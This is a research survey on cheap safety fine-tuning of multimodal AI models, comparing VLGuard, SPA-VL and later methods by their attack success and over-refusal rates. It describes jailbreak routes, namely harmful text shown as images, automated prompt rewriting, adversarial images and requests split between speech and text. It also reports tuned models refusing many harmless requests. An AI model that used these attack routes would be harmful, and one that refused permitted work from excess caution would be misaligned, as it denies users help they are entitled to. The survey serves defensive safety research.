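# Cheap Safety Fine-Tuning for Multimodal AI Models: Can It Restore Refusals Across Images, Audio and Text Without Reducing Helpfulness?

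## How multimodal models lose refusals, and how the loss is measured

A multimodal AI model is a language model that takes in images, audio or video as well as text. Each kind of input or output is called a modality, and an omni-modal model accepts several together, often text, images, audio and video. Before release, developers usually train a language model to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for fraud or violence. From 2023 onwards, researchers noticed that these refusals often weakened after a model was extended to process images or audio. The extended model could answer a question that the original had refused when the question came with a picture, and sometimes even when it came as plain text.

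One proposed remedy is safety fine-tuning, a short extra round of training meant to make a finished model refuse harmful requests. Whether a small, inexpensive round can restore refusals in every modality without making the model less useful depends partly on what went wrong when the model was extended to new modalities. It also depends on how researchers count refusals, which is less settled than one would think from the published percentages.

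### Encoder, projector, backbone

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An encoder turns an image into a list of vectors. A projector, typically a very small network, maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, called the backbone. The backbone processes them together with the words of the request and generates the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open model family, where the projected image vectors enter the backbone's context in the same way as the embeddings of text tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes as single units).

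The backbone is by far the largest part. STEP3-VL-10B, for example, joins an encoder of 1.8 billion weights to Qwen3-8B, a text model of about 8 billion (*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, 2026). The projector between the encoder and the backbone mainly compresses the image features. In Qwen3-VL, it is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Speech models follow the same plan with an encoder for sound, and many also start from a ready-made text model. Ultravox, for instance, uses a Llama-3.1-8B backbone (*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, 2026).

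A model built this way inherits the backbone's refusals. The developer then trains it on images paired with questions and good answers, a stage called visual instruction tuning. Recipes differ in which parts of the model they train. The MiniGPT-4 recipe, from 2023, trains only the projector. The recipe for LLaVA-v1.5, the standard research model of 2023–24, trains the projector and backbone but not the encoder. The Qwen2.5-VL recipe trains all three parts together in its second stage.

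Adding image input to a language model can weaken its refusals in two ways. First, updating the backbone can overwrite its safety training, especially since the image data contain almost no refusals, so the model learns to answer whatever comes with a picture (a compliance bias). Second, the backbone can fail even with its weights unchanged, because image vectors differ from the text on which it learned to refuse. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) argues that training aligns visual inputs with text in meaning but not in safety, and its attack results support this. Harmful questions presented as pictures of text got answers in 82.5% of cases on average across six open models. Three of the six were versions of MiniGPT-4 with untouched backbones, and given the overall average, those three must have averaged at least 65%. Some of the ten topics, such as financial advice, are ones that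 many backbones rarely refuse anyway, so not all of these answers reflect lost refusals.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) identifies the distance between image and text representations as a key cause of the damage, and reports that even blank or irrelevant images can trigger harmful answers. In an earlier test, *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) paired harmful questions with either a relevant or a random image. With random images, LLaVA-v1.5 answered only 5.1% of the questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech. It answered far more when the images were relevant, which points instead to the image's content as the cause. Both findings can hold if any image weakens refusal somewhat and a relevant one weakens it much more, but they suggest different fixes.

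### The 2024 comparison of backbones with the models built on them

The cleanest measurement of the overwriting comes from Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, who also built VLGuard, a set of image-text examples for safety training. They gave identical text prompts, with no image, to a backbone and to the multimodal model built on it, so any difference must come from the changed weights. The prompts came from AdvBench, a list of 500 harmful instructions, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that merely sound alarming. They ran the AdvBench prompts both as written and with an added line pressing the model to agree. They counted a prompt as answered if the reply contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, and scored the replies again with Llama-Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

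| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, pressed to agree | XSTest unsafe | XSTest safe | XSTest unsafe, by Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B (backbone) | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 83.1 | 8.0 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B (backbone) | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 75.2 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 | 1.0 |
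| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 83.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (backbone) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 68.4 | 2.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 | 6.5 |

*Percentage of prompts answered. All columns but the last use phrase matching.*

Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest (19 of 200), while LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 26.5% (53 of 200). The share of safe prompts answered rose by about as much, from 74.0% to 91.2%. So image training made the model more likely to answer both harmful and safe prompts, and for the safe ones this was an improvement.

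Zong and colleagues then tested whether unsafe training data caused the loss. They retrained the models without the 247 examples in LLaVA's mix that Llama-Guard flagged as unsafe, which were well under 0.1% of the total. The 7B model's rate of complying with unsafe XSTest prompts fell to 22.5%, recovering 4 of the 17 points lost. The larger model's rate fell to 6.5%, close to its backbone's 5.5%, though it still complied much more often than the backbone when pressed to agree. Unsafe examples explain some of the loss, and harmless image training seems to account for most of the rest, at least in the smaller model.

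The loss is real, but the last column shows that its size depends on the model, the test and the scorer. By Llama-Guard's count, the 7B model still shows the loss, but at lower rates (1.5% to 11.0%), and the 13B models show none on XSTest. On plain AdvBench, Llama-Guard scored the cleaned 7B model as worse than the original (9.4% against 6.9%).

These are also old models. In *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, an omni-modal model, before adding their own safety training. The 7B version answered 26.0% of a sample of harmful MM-SafetyBench questions when they were asked as text, and about 38% when an image carried the harmful part. That gap of about 12 points is smaller than LLaVA's gap of about 31 points on the same benchmark, though different judges scored the two models.

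### Where the harm can sit

A repair has to deal with several kinds of request, and success on one says little about the next.

The simplest kind of harmful input pairs harmful text with a harmless image. The harm is clear from the text alone, so a backbone with intact refusals should reject it. In the second kind, the image is harmful but the text may be an innocent "explain this", so the model must recognise what the image shows, such as a hateful meme or someone's private documents. The third kind is harmful text shown as an image, which the model has to read and then treat as it would typed text.

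An image and a text that are each harmless alone can also be harmful in combination. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) introduced MMSafeAware, a benchmark in which every unsafe case is such a pair. A filter that inspects the image and the text separately cannot catch these cases. A cross-modal jailbreak is an input that an attacker uses to get a harmful answer by any such route, with some or all of the harmful content outside the text.

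Speech is a fifth case, and it differs from images. Recent models largely keep their refusals when someone speaks a harmful request. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) measured refusal above 91% for every open model it tested without jailbreak prompting, and Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in audio (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). Whether audio or text produces worse replies varies by model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found somewhat more toxic replies to audio from Phi-4 and to text from Qwen2. Refusals can drop sharply when a request is split between speech and text. Kumar and colleagues found that the 3B Qwen2.5-Omni answered 16.5% of plainly spoken harmful requests, but 81.3% when only the harmful word was spoken, spelled out, and a written prompt pressed for an answer. That prompt surely accounts for part of the increase.

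### What safety fine-tuning optimises

Whatever the modality, the basic training recipe is the same. The trainer collects harmful requests with refusals as target replies, and harmless requests with ordinary answers, and adjusts the model's weights θ to make both kinds of target more likely. As a loss to minimise, this reads:

$$L(\theta) = \beta \, L_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\beta)\, L_{\text{answer}}$$

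$$L_{\text{refuse}} = -\log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_{\text{harm}}), \qquad L_{\text{answer}} = -\log P_\theta(y_{\text{resp}} \mid x_{\text{safe}})$$

Here x is a request, y is the target reply, and each loss is an average over its examples. The loss is small when the model gives the target reply a high probability. Kumar and colleagues write the same objective as a weighted sum of probabilities to maximise.

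The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much mistakes on harmful requests count relative to mistakes on harmless ones. At β = 0 the formula is ordinary instruction tuning, and the model learns no refusals. At β = 1 the model could fit every training example perfectly by refusing everything. Many trainers set β only implicitly, through their choice of data. If all examples count equally, β is the share that are harmful. Kumar and colleagues used about 6,200 harmful and 10,000 harmless questions, which would put β near 0.38. When training their own variant of the method, they set β to 0.7, which shifts the weighting considerably towards refusal.

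The weights that this loss adjusts need not be all of the model's weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The factor s is a fixed scale. A higher rank allows a richer correction but means training more numbers. Kumar and colleagues used rank 8, while *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), which describes another safety training method for vision-language models, used 128.

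LoRA can weaken a model's refusals more than full training does. In the 2024 comparison by Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 31.0% of unsafe XSTest prompts after training on images with LoRA, compared with 26.5% after full training on the same data. When they removed the flagged examples, the rates were similar, at 21.5% with LoRA and 22.5% with full training. They suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including bad ones. If so, that would be an advantage in a repair, which is meant to use few examples.

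### Counting refusals

The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Its counterpart is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, usually because they superficially resemble harmful ones. For a model M, a set of harmful requests H and a set of harmless requests S:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of } q \in H \text{ where a judge counts } M(q) \text{ as an answer}}{|H|}$$

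$$\text{Over-refusal} = \frac{\text{number of } q \in S \text{ where a judge counts } M(q) \text{ as a refusal}}{|S|}$$

Over-refusal is one half of what a repair can cost in utility. The other half is performance on ordinary tasks, which capability benchmarks measure.

Five benchmarks recur in this literature:

- MM-SafetyBench, by Liu and colleagues, has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, each with three images (a generated picture, the key phrase as text, and both together), which makes 5,040 pairs.
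- FigStep, by Gong and colleagues, shows 500 harmful questions on ten topics as images of text.
- JailBreakV-28K, which Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, assembled under 16 safety policies, has 20,000 text jailbreaks paired with assorted images and 8,000 image-based attacks.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, is text only: 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous ("kill a Python process") and 200 unsafe ones.
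- MOSSBench, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, has 300 harmless image requests that tend to trigger refusals, such as a question about a picture with a toy weapon or an anti-violence poster.

Averages over these sets can mislead. Over 70% of JailBreakV-28K tests text attacks, which Luo and colleagues found work whatever the image shows. Five of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios concern political topics or professional advice, where LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 79% to 95% of questions without any image. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) therefore reports only the other eight. Over all 13 scenarios, the published average for LLaVA-v1.5-7B rises from 41% with text alone to 72% with the combined images, an increase of 31 points. Over the eight plainly harmful scenarios, it rises from about 11% to 56%, an increase of about 45 points.

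A low ASR can also be misleading, because a model that misreads the image and rambles has neither answered nor refused. Liu and colleagues therefore report a separate refusal rate. They found that IDEFICS, an open model from 2023, looked safe mostly because its replies were irrelevant.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how replies are judged. String matching, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot", is fast and free but crude. In an example from Röttger and colleagues, it counted a reply beginning "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. It also misses refusals that are worded in unexpected ways. Human annotators found that Mistral-7B refused 36% of the unsafe prompts at least in part, while string matching gave a figure of 7.5% and GPT-4 as judge gave 27.5%. GPT-4 was poor at spotting partial refusals and sometimes declined to classify very harmful replies. Still,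 all three methods ranked the models in the same order.

Llama-Guard instead classifies whether the reply is harmful. String matching counts a vague reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, but Llama-Guard may well classify it as safe, which helps explain the lower figures in the table above. Llama-Guard also misses some harmful replies, such as a fake product review that LLaVA wrote on request.

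Newer judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. Kumar and colleagues compared Claude 3.7's verdicts on 202 replies with the majority verdict of trained linguists and found good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect), though the linguists agreed less well with one another. A judge that grades on a scale also needs a cut-off for what counts as a successful attack. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) counts only the worst score, 5 out of 5, which Qwen3-VL-8B got on 13.2% of 500 jailbreak requests, so its reported attack success rate is 13.2%. Another 44.0% of the model's replies scored 4, and counting those as well would raise the rate to 57.2%.

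Over-refusal figures have the same weakness. On MOSSBench, human raters found that LLaVA-v1.5-7B refused 6.7% of harmless requests, while GPT-4V as the rater put the figure at 12.3%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a higher rate, 21.0%, for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking before any repair. A recent model may therefore have less room for added caution than LLaVA had.

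### Four meanings of "cheap"

Papers on this subject call their methods cheap, light or efficient, and mean different things by it.

Safety fine-tuning can be called "cheap" because it uses few examples, takes little computation or trains few weights. VLGuard's training set has about 3,000 pairs of instruction and response, and Kumar and colleagues used about 16,000, all of them text. Zong and colleagues repaired LLaVA-v1.5-7B in under an hour on two A100 graphics processors, and *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* reports three to four hours for Qwen models. Kumar and colleagues trained about 27 million weights in their version of the 3B Qwen2.5-Omni. A method that takes little computation doesn't always train few weights, since Zong and colleagues used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.

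The fourth meaning of "cheap" is that the method adds no computation per answer, which may matter most for a service with many users. Plain fine-tuning meets this standard because a LoRA correction can be merged into the original weights after training. Putting a written safety instruction before every request requires no training but adds processing time to each one. Liu and colleagues used such an instruction to cut LLaVA-v1.5-7B's attack success rate from 77% to 16% on a small version of their benchmark. On the 3B Qwen2.5-Omni, a similar instruction only reduced the success rate of image attacks from 37.9% to 25.8%. Methods that make the model check a request before replying fall somewhere between fine-tuning and written instructions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their check, which runs once over the whole prompt, could become a bottleneck when prompts are long.

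None of this includes the cost of making the examples. Zong and colleagues used GPT-4V to write theirs and stopped at 2,000 training images because of the expense.

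## The view that a few thousand image-text examples are enough

If image training erodes refusals largely because the image data contain almost none, the obvious fix is to add some. Zong and colleagues made this case in 2024 with VLGuard. After training on 2,000 images with suitable requests and replies, their models refused nearly all the harmful image requests in their tests and kept their scores on capability benchmarks. Later work on newer models has mostly reproduced the fall in harmful answers, but not with so little loss of helpfulness, at least when using the original examples.

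### Building VLGuard

Zong and colleagues took their harm categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and discrimination, with nine subcategories. The training images came from five existing collections: 900 users' photographs from a dataset on image privacy, 500 hateful memes, 300 images of objects such as weapons or cigarettes, 200 misleading advertisements and 100 political memes.

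GPT-4V then classified each image as harmful or harmless and wrote the text to go with it. For a harmful image, it wrote one request and a reply that refuses and explains why. For a harmless image, it wrote an ordinary question with an answer, and a request that OpenAI's policy forbids with a refusal. For example, a photograph of a woman watching a musician comes with a question about her expression and a request for personal details about the people shown. Because the same image appears with both an answer and a refusal, a model trained on these examples has to use the request to decide whether to refuse.

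Each harmful image, however, comes only with a refusal, so the training data has no examples of helping someone understand a hateful meme.

According to the paper, the training set has 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images. With one pair for each harmful image and two for each harmless one, that makes 3,023 pairs. A breakdown in the appendix reverses the two counts, which would make 2,977. Either way, 2,000 of the pairs are refusals and about 1,000 are ordinary answers. One of the researchers also labelled 100 samples without seeing GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with 81. Of the 50 that GPT-4 had called safe, the researcher judged 11 unsafe. About a fifth of the labels are therefore debatable, which probably matters less for teaching a model to refuse than for teaching it when not to refuse.

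### Two ways to add the examples

Post-hoc tuning starts from a finished model. Zong and colleagues combined VLGuard with 5,000 random examples from the model's original training data and trained on the mixture three times, in batches of 128. This took only about 190 weight updates, which is why training finished in under an hour. The 5,000 ordinary examples are essential, since a model tuned on VLGuard alone refused most of XSTest's safe prompts. Text instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, worked about as well, so the ordinary examples don't have to come from the original data or contain images.

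Mixed tuning adds VLGuard to the full instruction-tuning data and trains the model once on everything. It requires almost no extra computation, but only if the developer is about to train the model anyway.

The two recipes give refusals very different weights. With VLGuard alone, β, the weight on refusals in the loss given earlier, is about 0.66, and adding the 5,000 ordinary examples lowers it to 0.25. In mixed tuning, VLGuard makes up only 0.3% of LLaVA's data, so β is at most about 0.003. Mixed tuning worked even with so little weight on refusals, which is perhaps the best evidence for the small-dataset view.

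### Results on the models of 2023–24

| Model | FigStep | Harmless image, harmful request | Harmful image | AdvBench, pressed to agree | XSTest unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 90.4 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 26.5 |
| with post-hoc tuning | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| with mixed tuning | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 92.9 | 80.7 | 55.9 | 74.2 | 10.0 |
| with post-hoc tuning | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
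| with mixed tuning | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 22.5 | 16.5 |
| with post-hoc tuning | 2.0 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| with mixed tuning | 0.0 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

*Percentage of requests answered, by phrase matching. The second and third columns are from VLGuard's own test set. LLaVA rows are for full fine-tuning.*

The 7B LLaVA answered requests about 321 of the 442 harmful test images before fine-tuning and one afterwards. A steep fall was to be expected, because the test images come from the same five collections as the training images and GPT-4V wrote the requests for both. FigStep is a harder test because it uses pictures of typed harmful questions, which VLGuard doesn't contain. But VLGuard's memes and advertisements often contain text, so text in images was not entirely new to the model.

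On text, the tuned LLaVA models refused more than their backbones ever had. When pressed to agree, the 7B post-hoc model answered 13.1% of AdvBench prompts, against 69.4% for its backbone. On unsafe XSTest prompts the rates were 6.0% and 9.5%. So VLGuard taught new refusals as well as bringing back lost ones. (Training on text-only safety examples improved the text scores too, but left FigStep at 87%.)

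Capability scores hardly changed. The researchers averaged two language benchmarks, MMLU and AlpacaEval, with two image benchmarks, ScienceQA and VizWiz. The 7B LLaVA scored 55.2 before tuning, 56.3 after post-hoc tuning with LoRA and 56.5 after mixed tuning. The 13B model started at 59.3 and scored 59.1 after full post-hoc tuning and 60.5 after mixed tuning. Differences this small may be noise, but the averages show no clear loss.

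Three human raters also compared replies from before and after tuning, without knowing which was which. They preferred the 7B post-hoc model's replies in 93% of cases where a harmless image came with a harmful request, in 97% of cases with a harmful image, and in 55% of cases with ordinary requests. Each figure comes from only 30 requests, so the margin of error near an even split is roughly 18 points either way. The safety gain is far too large to be chance, but the comparison is only a weak test of whether ordinary replies stayed as good. The 13B mixed model's 42% on ordinary requests, for example, could be chance or a real decline.

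### Fewer examples, and a missing category

Zong and colleagues next varied the safety data from 100 to 2,000 samples while keeping the ordinary data fixed. A small number was enough to make LLaVA refuse plainly worded harmful prompts. More samples mainly helped against prompts with an added line pressing the model to agree, and the model still answered most safe prompts. The results they discuss from this experiment all come from text prompts, so it shows less clearly how many images a model needs in training.

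They also tested whether the model would refuse kinds of harm missing from its training. They drew 500 images from VLGuard, leaving out everything related to privacy, and tuned LLaVA on them with the usual 5,000 ordinary examples. The model still refused every privacy-related request about a harmful image in the test set. This is encouraging, since no dataset can cover every harm. But a model that had only become more likely to refuse any suspicious picture would also pass this test. Ruling that out would require testing the model on harmless pictures of the same kind, such as a photograph of a crowd with an innocent question.

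### Attacks that still work

The researchers describe VLGuard as an initial layer of safety and warn that more sophisticated attacks could still get through. Their own tests support this. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target answers. This attack succeeded on 62% of requests against the original 7B LLaVA, 34% against the post-hoc model and 20% against the mixed model. The researchers limited the number of rewriting rounds to save computation, so an attacker who used more rounds might succeed more often.

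In the other attack, which is white-box, the attacker uses the model's weights to compute a disruptive image. Replacing an ordinary image with the computed one raised the original model's rate of toxic output from 39.0% to 49.1%, and the post-hoc model's from 15.2% to 37.9%. Under attack, the post-hoc model was therefore about as toxic as the original model was with an ordinary image. This limit matters in practice because VLGuard was meant to repair open models, whose weights anyone can download.

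### Thirty times as much data

One might suspect that a set larger than VLGuard would do much better, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, built one with 93,258 training samples, about thirty times as many as VLGuard. Each sample has an image, a question and two replies, one marked as better. Such preference data allow a different kind of training. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for one sample is

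$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the image and question, y⁺ the better reply and y⁻ the worse one. P₀ is the model before training, P_θ the model being trained, σ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and τ a fixed scale. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one, compared with P₀. DPO also shows the model replies to avoid, which ordinary fine-tuning does not. Zhang and colleagues also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model to produce high-scoring replies.

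Automation made the dataset possible. Gemini wrote three questions of varying difficulty for each of about 32,000 training images, and twelve models supplied candidate replies. GPT-4V compared each pair of replies twice, once in each order, for harmlessness and helpfulness. This required about 200,000 comparisons for the whole dataset, whereas GPT-4V had only 2,000 images to process for VLGuard's training set. The data is also noisier, since a classifier flagged 11.7% of the preferred replies as unsafe.

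The gains are large. DPO cut the ASR of the 7B LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench from 20.5% to 0.6%, and PPO cut it to 0.45%. General capability did not decline significantly. More useful for the question of size is a series of DPO runs on growing amounts of the data:

| Training samples | MM-SafetyBench ASR | AdvBench ASR, pressed to agree | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9 | 99.6 | 24.1 |
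| 1,000 | 18.8 | 96.7 | 35.7 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 40.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 45.7 |
| 90,000 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.6 |

*Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, in percent. The helpfulness score is from the dataset's own test, HelpEval.*

A thousand preference pairs barely improved results on these two safety tests, 5,000 produced most of the improvement on image requests, and safety stopped improving at around 30,000. Helpfulness kept rising up to the largest amount of data tested. The extra data therefore improved resistance to pressure and the quality of replies more than it improved basic refusals. A few hundred VLGuard examples seem to achieve more than a thousand preference pairs do. This may be because they demonstrate refusals directly, though the two teams also used different training settings.

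The content of the pairs mattered as much as their number. The ASR on AdvBench with the added line was 6.5% after training on about 10,000 pairs from all twelve models, but 65.4% after training on the same number from only the three safest models, presumably because those pairs included too few bad replies for the model to learn from.

Comparing the two papers' datasets directly would be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA answered 98.1% of plain AdvBench prompts before any safety training, while Zong and colleagues report 6.5%. Differences in judging alone probably don't explain so large a gap, which suggests that the papers used different prompts or model versions. SPA-VL's apparent advantage therefore comes partly from a much worse starting point.

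### VLGuard on newer models

VLGuard became a standard baseline in 2025, so several teams have applied it to models its makers had not tested. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* reports the most favourable results. On Qwen3-VL-8B, VLGuard cut the average ASR over three benchmarks from 38.8% to 14.4%. The ASR fell furthest on FigStep, from 32.4% to 3.8%, but only from 45.3% to 28.5% on questions from SPA-VL. VLGuard had the best capability score of the three defences compared, but the tuned model refused 9% of ordinary questions in a general test of image understanding.

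Other teams found a much higher price.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking (Rong and colleagues) | safety score 90.6 → 96.9 | 27.0% → 98.3% |
| LLaVA-CoT (Yousaf and colleagues) | ASR 58.1% → 0.5% | 30.7% → 93.2% |
| R1-OneVision (Yousaf and colleagues) | ASR 60.3% → 0.2% | 33.4% → 85.2% |

*Before and after VLGuard tuning. The last column gives MOSSBench in the first row and the average of MOSSBench and MMSafeAware in the others.*

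All three are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that was already fairly safe, so fine-tuning had little room to improve it and a lot of room to make it worse. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage hardly showed on the usual benchmarks. LLaVA-CoT's average capability score fell only from 61.5 to 60.3, but that average includes a 17-point drop on ScienceQA and a 20-point rise on VizWiz.

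The measured loss of capability also depends on the benchmarks used. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) included questions about several images at once, which the original tests had not covered. On these, Qwen2-VL-7B dropped from 62.9 to 45.8 after post-hoc tuning, while InternVL2.5-8B lost only two points. The older LLaVA-v1.5-13B lost 13 points after mixed tuning, so the finding of almost no loss was partly a result of the benchmarks chosen in 2024.

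Ding and colleagues also tested requests that are safe in one pictured situation and dangerous in another. Training on VLGuard raised Qwen2-VL's share of proper responses in the dangerous situations from 5% to 62%, but lowered it in the safe ones from 99% to 64%. The model could still tell the two apart, but not well. When the pictures were replaced with a blank white image, it refused 42% of the harmless requests, compared with 18% when there was no image. This supports the less favorable reading of the privacy experiment, at least for this model, which is that training partly taught it to refuse requests because they came with an image.

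### Is the number at fault, or the examples?

These failures don't show that a few thousand examples are too few. Later teams may not have followed the whole recipe. Ding and colleagues report that general examples made up 33% of the VLGuard training data, which matches the 1,000 or so ordinary pairs inside VLGuard. The 5,000 additional examples would have raised that share to about 75%, so the team probably left them out. The original paper had already shown that leaving them out makes a model refuse far too much. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the older LLaVA-v1.5-13B still responded properly in 95% of the safe situations after the same training, compared with 64% for Qwen2-VL. Newer models therefore seem to generalise refusal more broadly.

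Another possible cause is the replies, many of which open with the same apology. Ding and colleagues kept VLGuard's images and requests but replaced the 2,000 refusals with short explanations of the danger followed by a safe response. Qwen2-VL's score on questions about several images recovered to 61.8, close to the original 62.9, and its FigStep ASR stayed at 0.2%. Its share of proper responses rose to 91% in the safe situations but fell back to 23% in the dangerous ones. The number of examples did not change, so the wording of the replies must account for much of the damage.

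Other small datasets have given similar results. Yousaf and colleagues trained LLaVA-CoT on about 4,000 examples with safe replies the model had written itself under guidance. It then refused 55.9% of harmless requests, compared with 71.7% when trained on a stronger model's replies to the same inputs, and its ASR was slightly lower. Rong and colleagues instead rewarded the model for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, using about 3,000 image-text pairs, many of them from VLGuard and SPA-VL. Their 4B model reached a safety score of 99.2 and refused 24.3% of MOSSBench requests, slightly less than before training.

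*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* uses the fewest refusals, 120 to 300 per model in a training set of about 3,000 or 4,000 examples. The harmless examples include the model's own correct answers to requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this training raised the refusal rate for harmful questions in a held-out set from 78.0% to 92.9%. It made the model refuse more harmless requests too, with refusals on MOSSBench rising from 15.3% to 24.7%. Refusals make up less than a tenth of its data, compared with two thirds of VLGuard. For recent models, it may well be better to train on more harmless examples than harmful ones.

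Some failures also seem impossible to fix with any number of refusal examples. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 195 everyday conversations in which the user means no harm but an earlier step has created a danger. In one, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare tomatoes on it. The right response is to help while pointing out the danger. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct handled the danger properly in 2.9% of the conversations before VLGuard tuning and 1.9% afterwards, and its rate of helpful assistance fell from 3.9% to 0.3%. Making a model more willing to refuse does not help if it overlooks the danger. The task is possible, since Claude Opus 5.5 handled 92.7% of the conversations safely.

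## The view that refusal is suppressed, not forgotten

A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but no longer refuses. Zong and colleagues describe what happened to LLaVA as forgetting, which suggests that a repair must reteach the model what is harmful. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's judgement of harm stays intact, but that it picks up a compliance bias because nearly every image example in training ends in an answer. If so, a repair needs only enough refusals to offset the bias, with no harmful examples, and developers could skip the most laborious part of building VLGuard.

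Wang and colleagues don't count the refusals in LLaVA's training data, but a count from a text instruction dataset makes the premise that they are rare plausible. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) had a language model label all 4.2 million examples in the OpenOrca dataset five times. A single pass marked about 3% of the replies as not delivering what the user asked for, and only 1.28% were marked in all five passes. Many of those were replies to unanswerable questions, so refusals on safety grounds must be rarer.

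### Taking VLGuard apart

Wang and colleagues first tried to find out which features of VLGuard make it effective. They trained four LLaVA models with LoRA on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with one feature changed at a time. The table shows the oldest of the four models and the one that behaved differently from the rest.

| Training data | LLaVA-v1.5-7B: MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | XSTest safe | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama-3-8B: MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | XSTest safe |
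|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 96.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 ordinary | 0.2 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| Two-turn conversations split | 0.2 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| Safe pairs dropped | 0.2 | 0.0 | 76.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| Images swapped for random ones | 0.2 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 0.1 | 38.4 | 86.4 |
| One-sentence refusals, no reasons | 0.1 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 76.8 |
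| Reasons written for harmless requests | 0.1 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 0.1 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 60.4 |

*Percentage of requests answered, by phrase matching.*

Almost every version brought the attack success rate close to zero. The exception was the Llama-3 model trained with swapped images, which answered 38.4% of FigStep's requests. This may be a quirk of one run, but the content of the training images should matter most on FigStep, because all the harmful content in that test is in the image.

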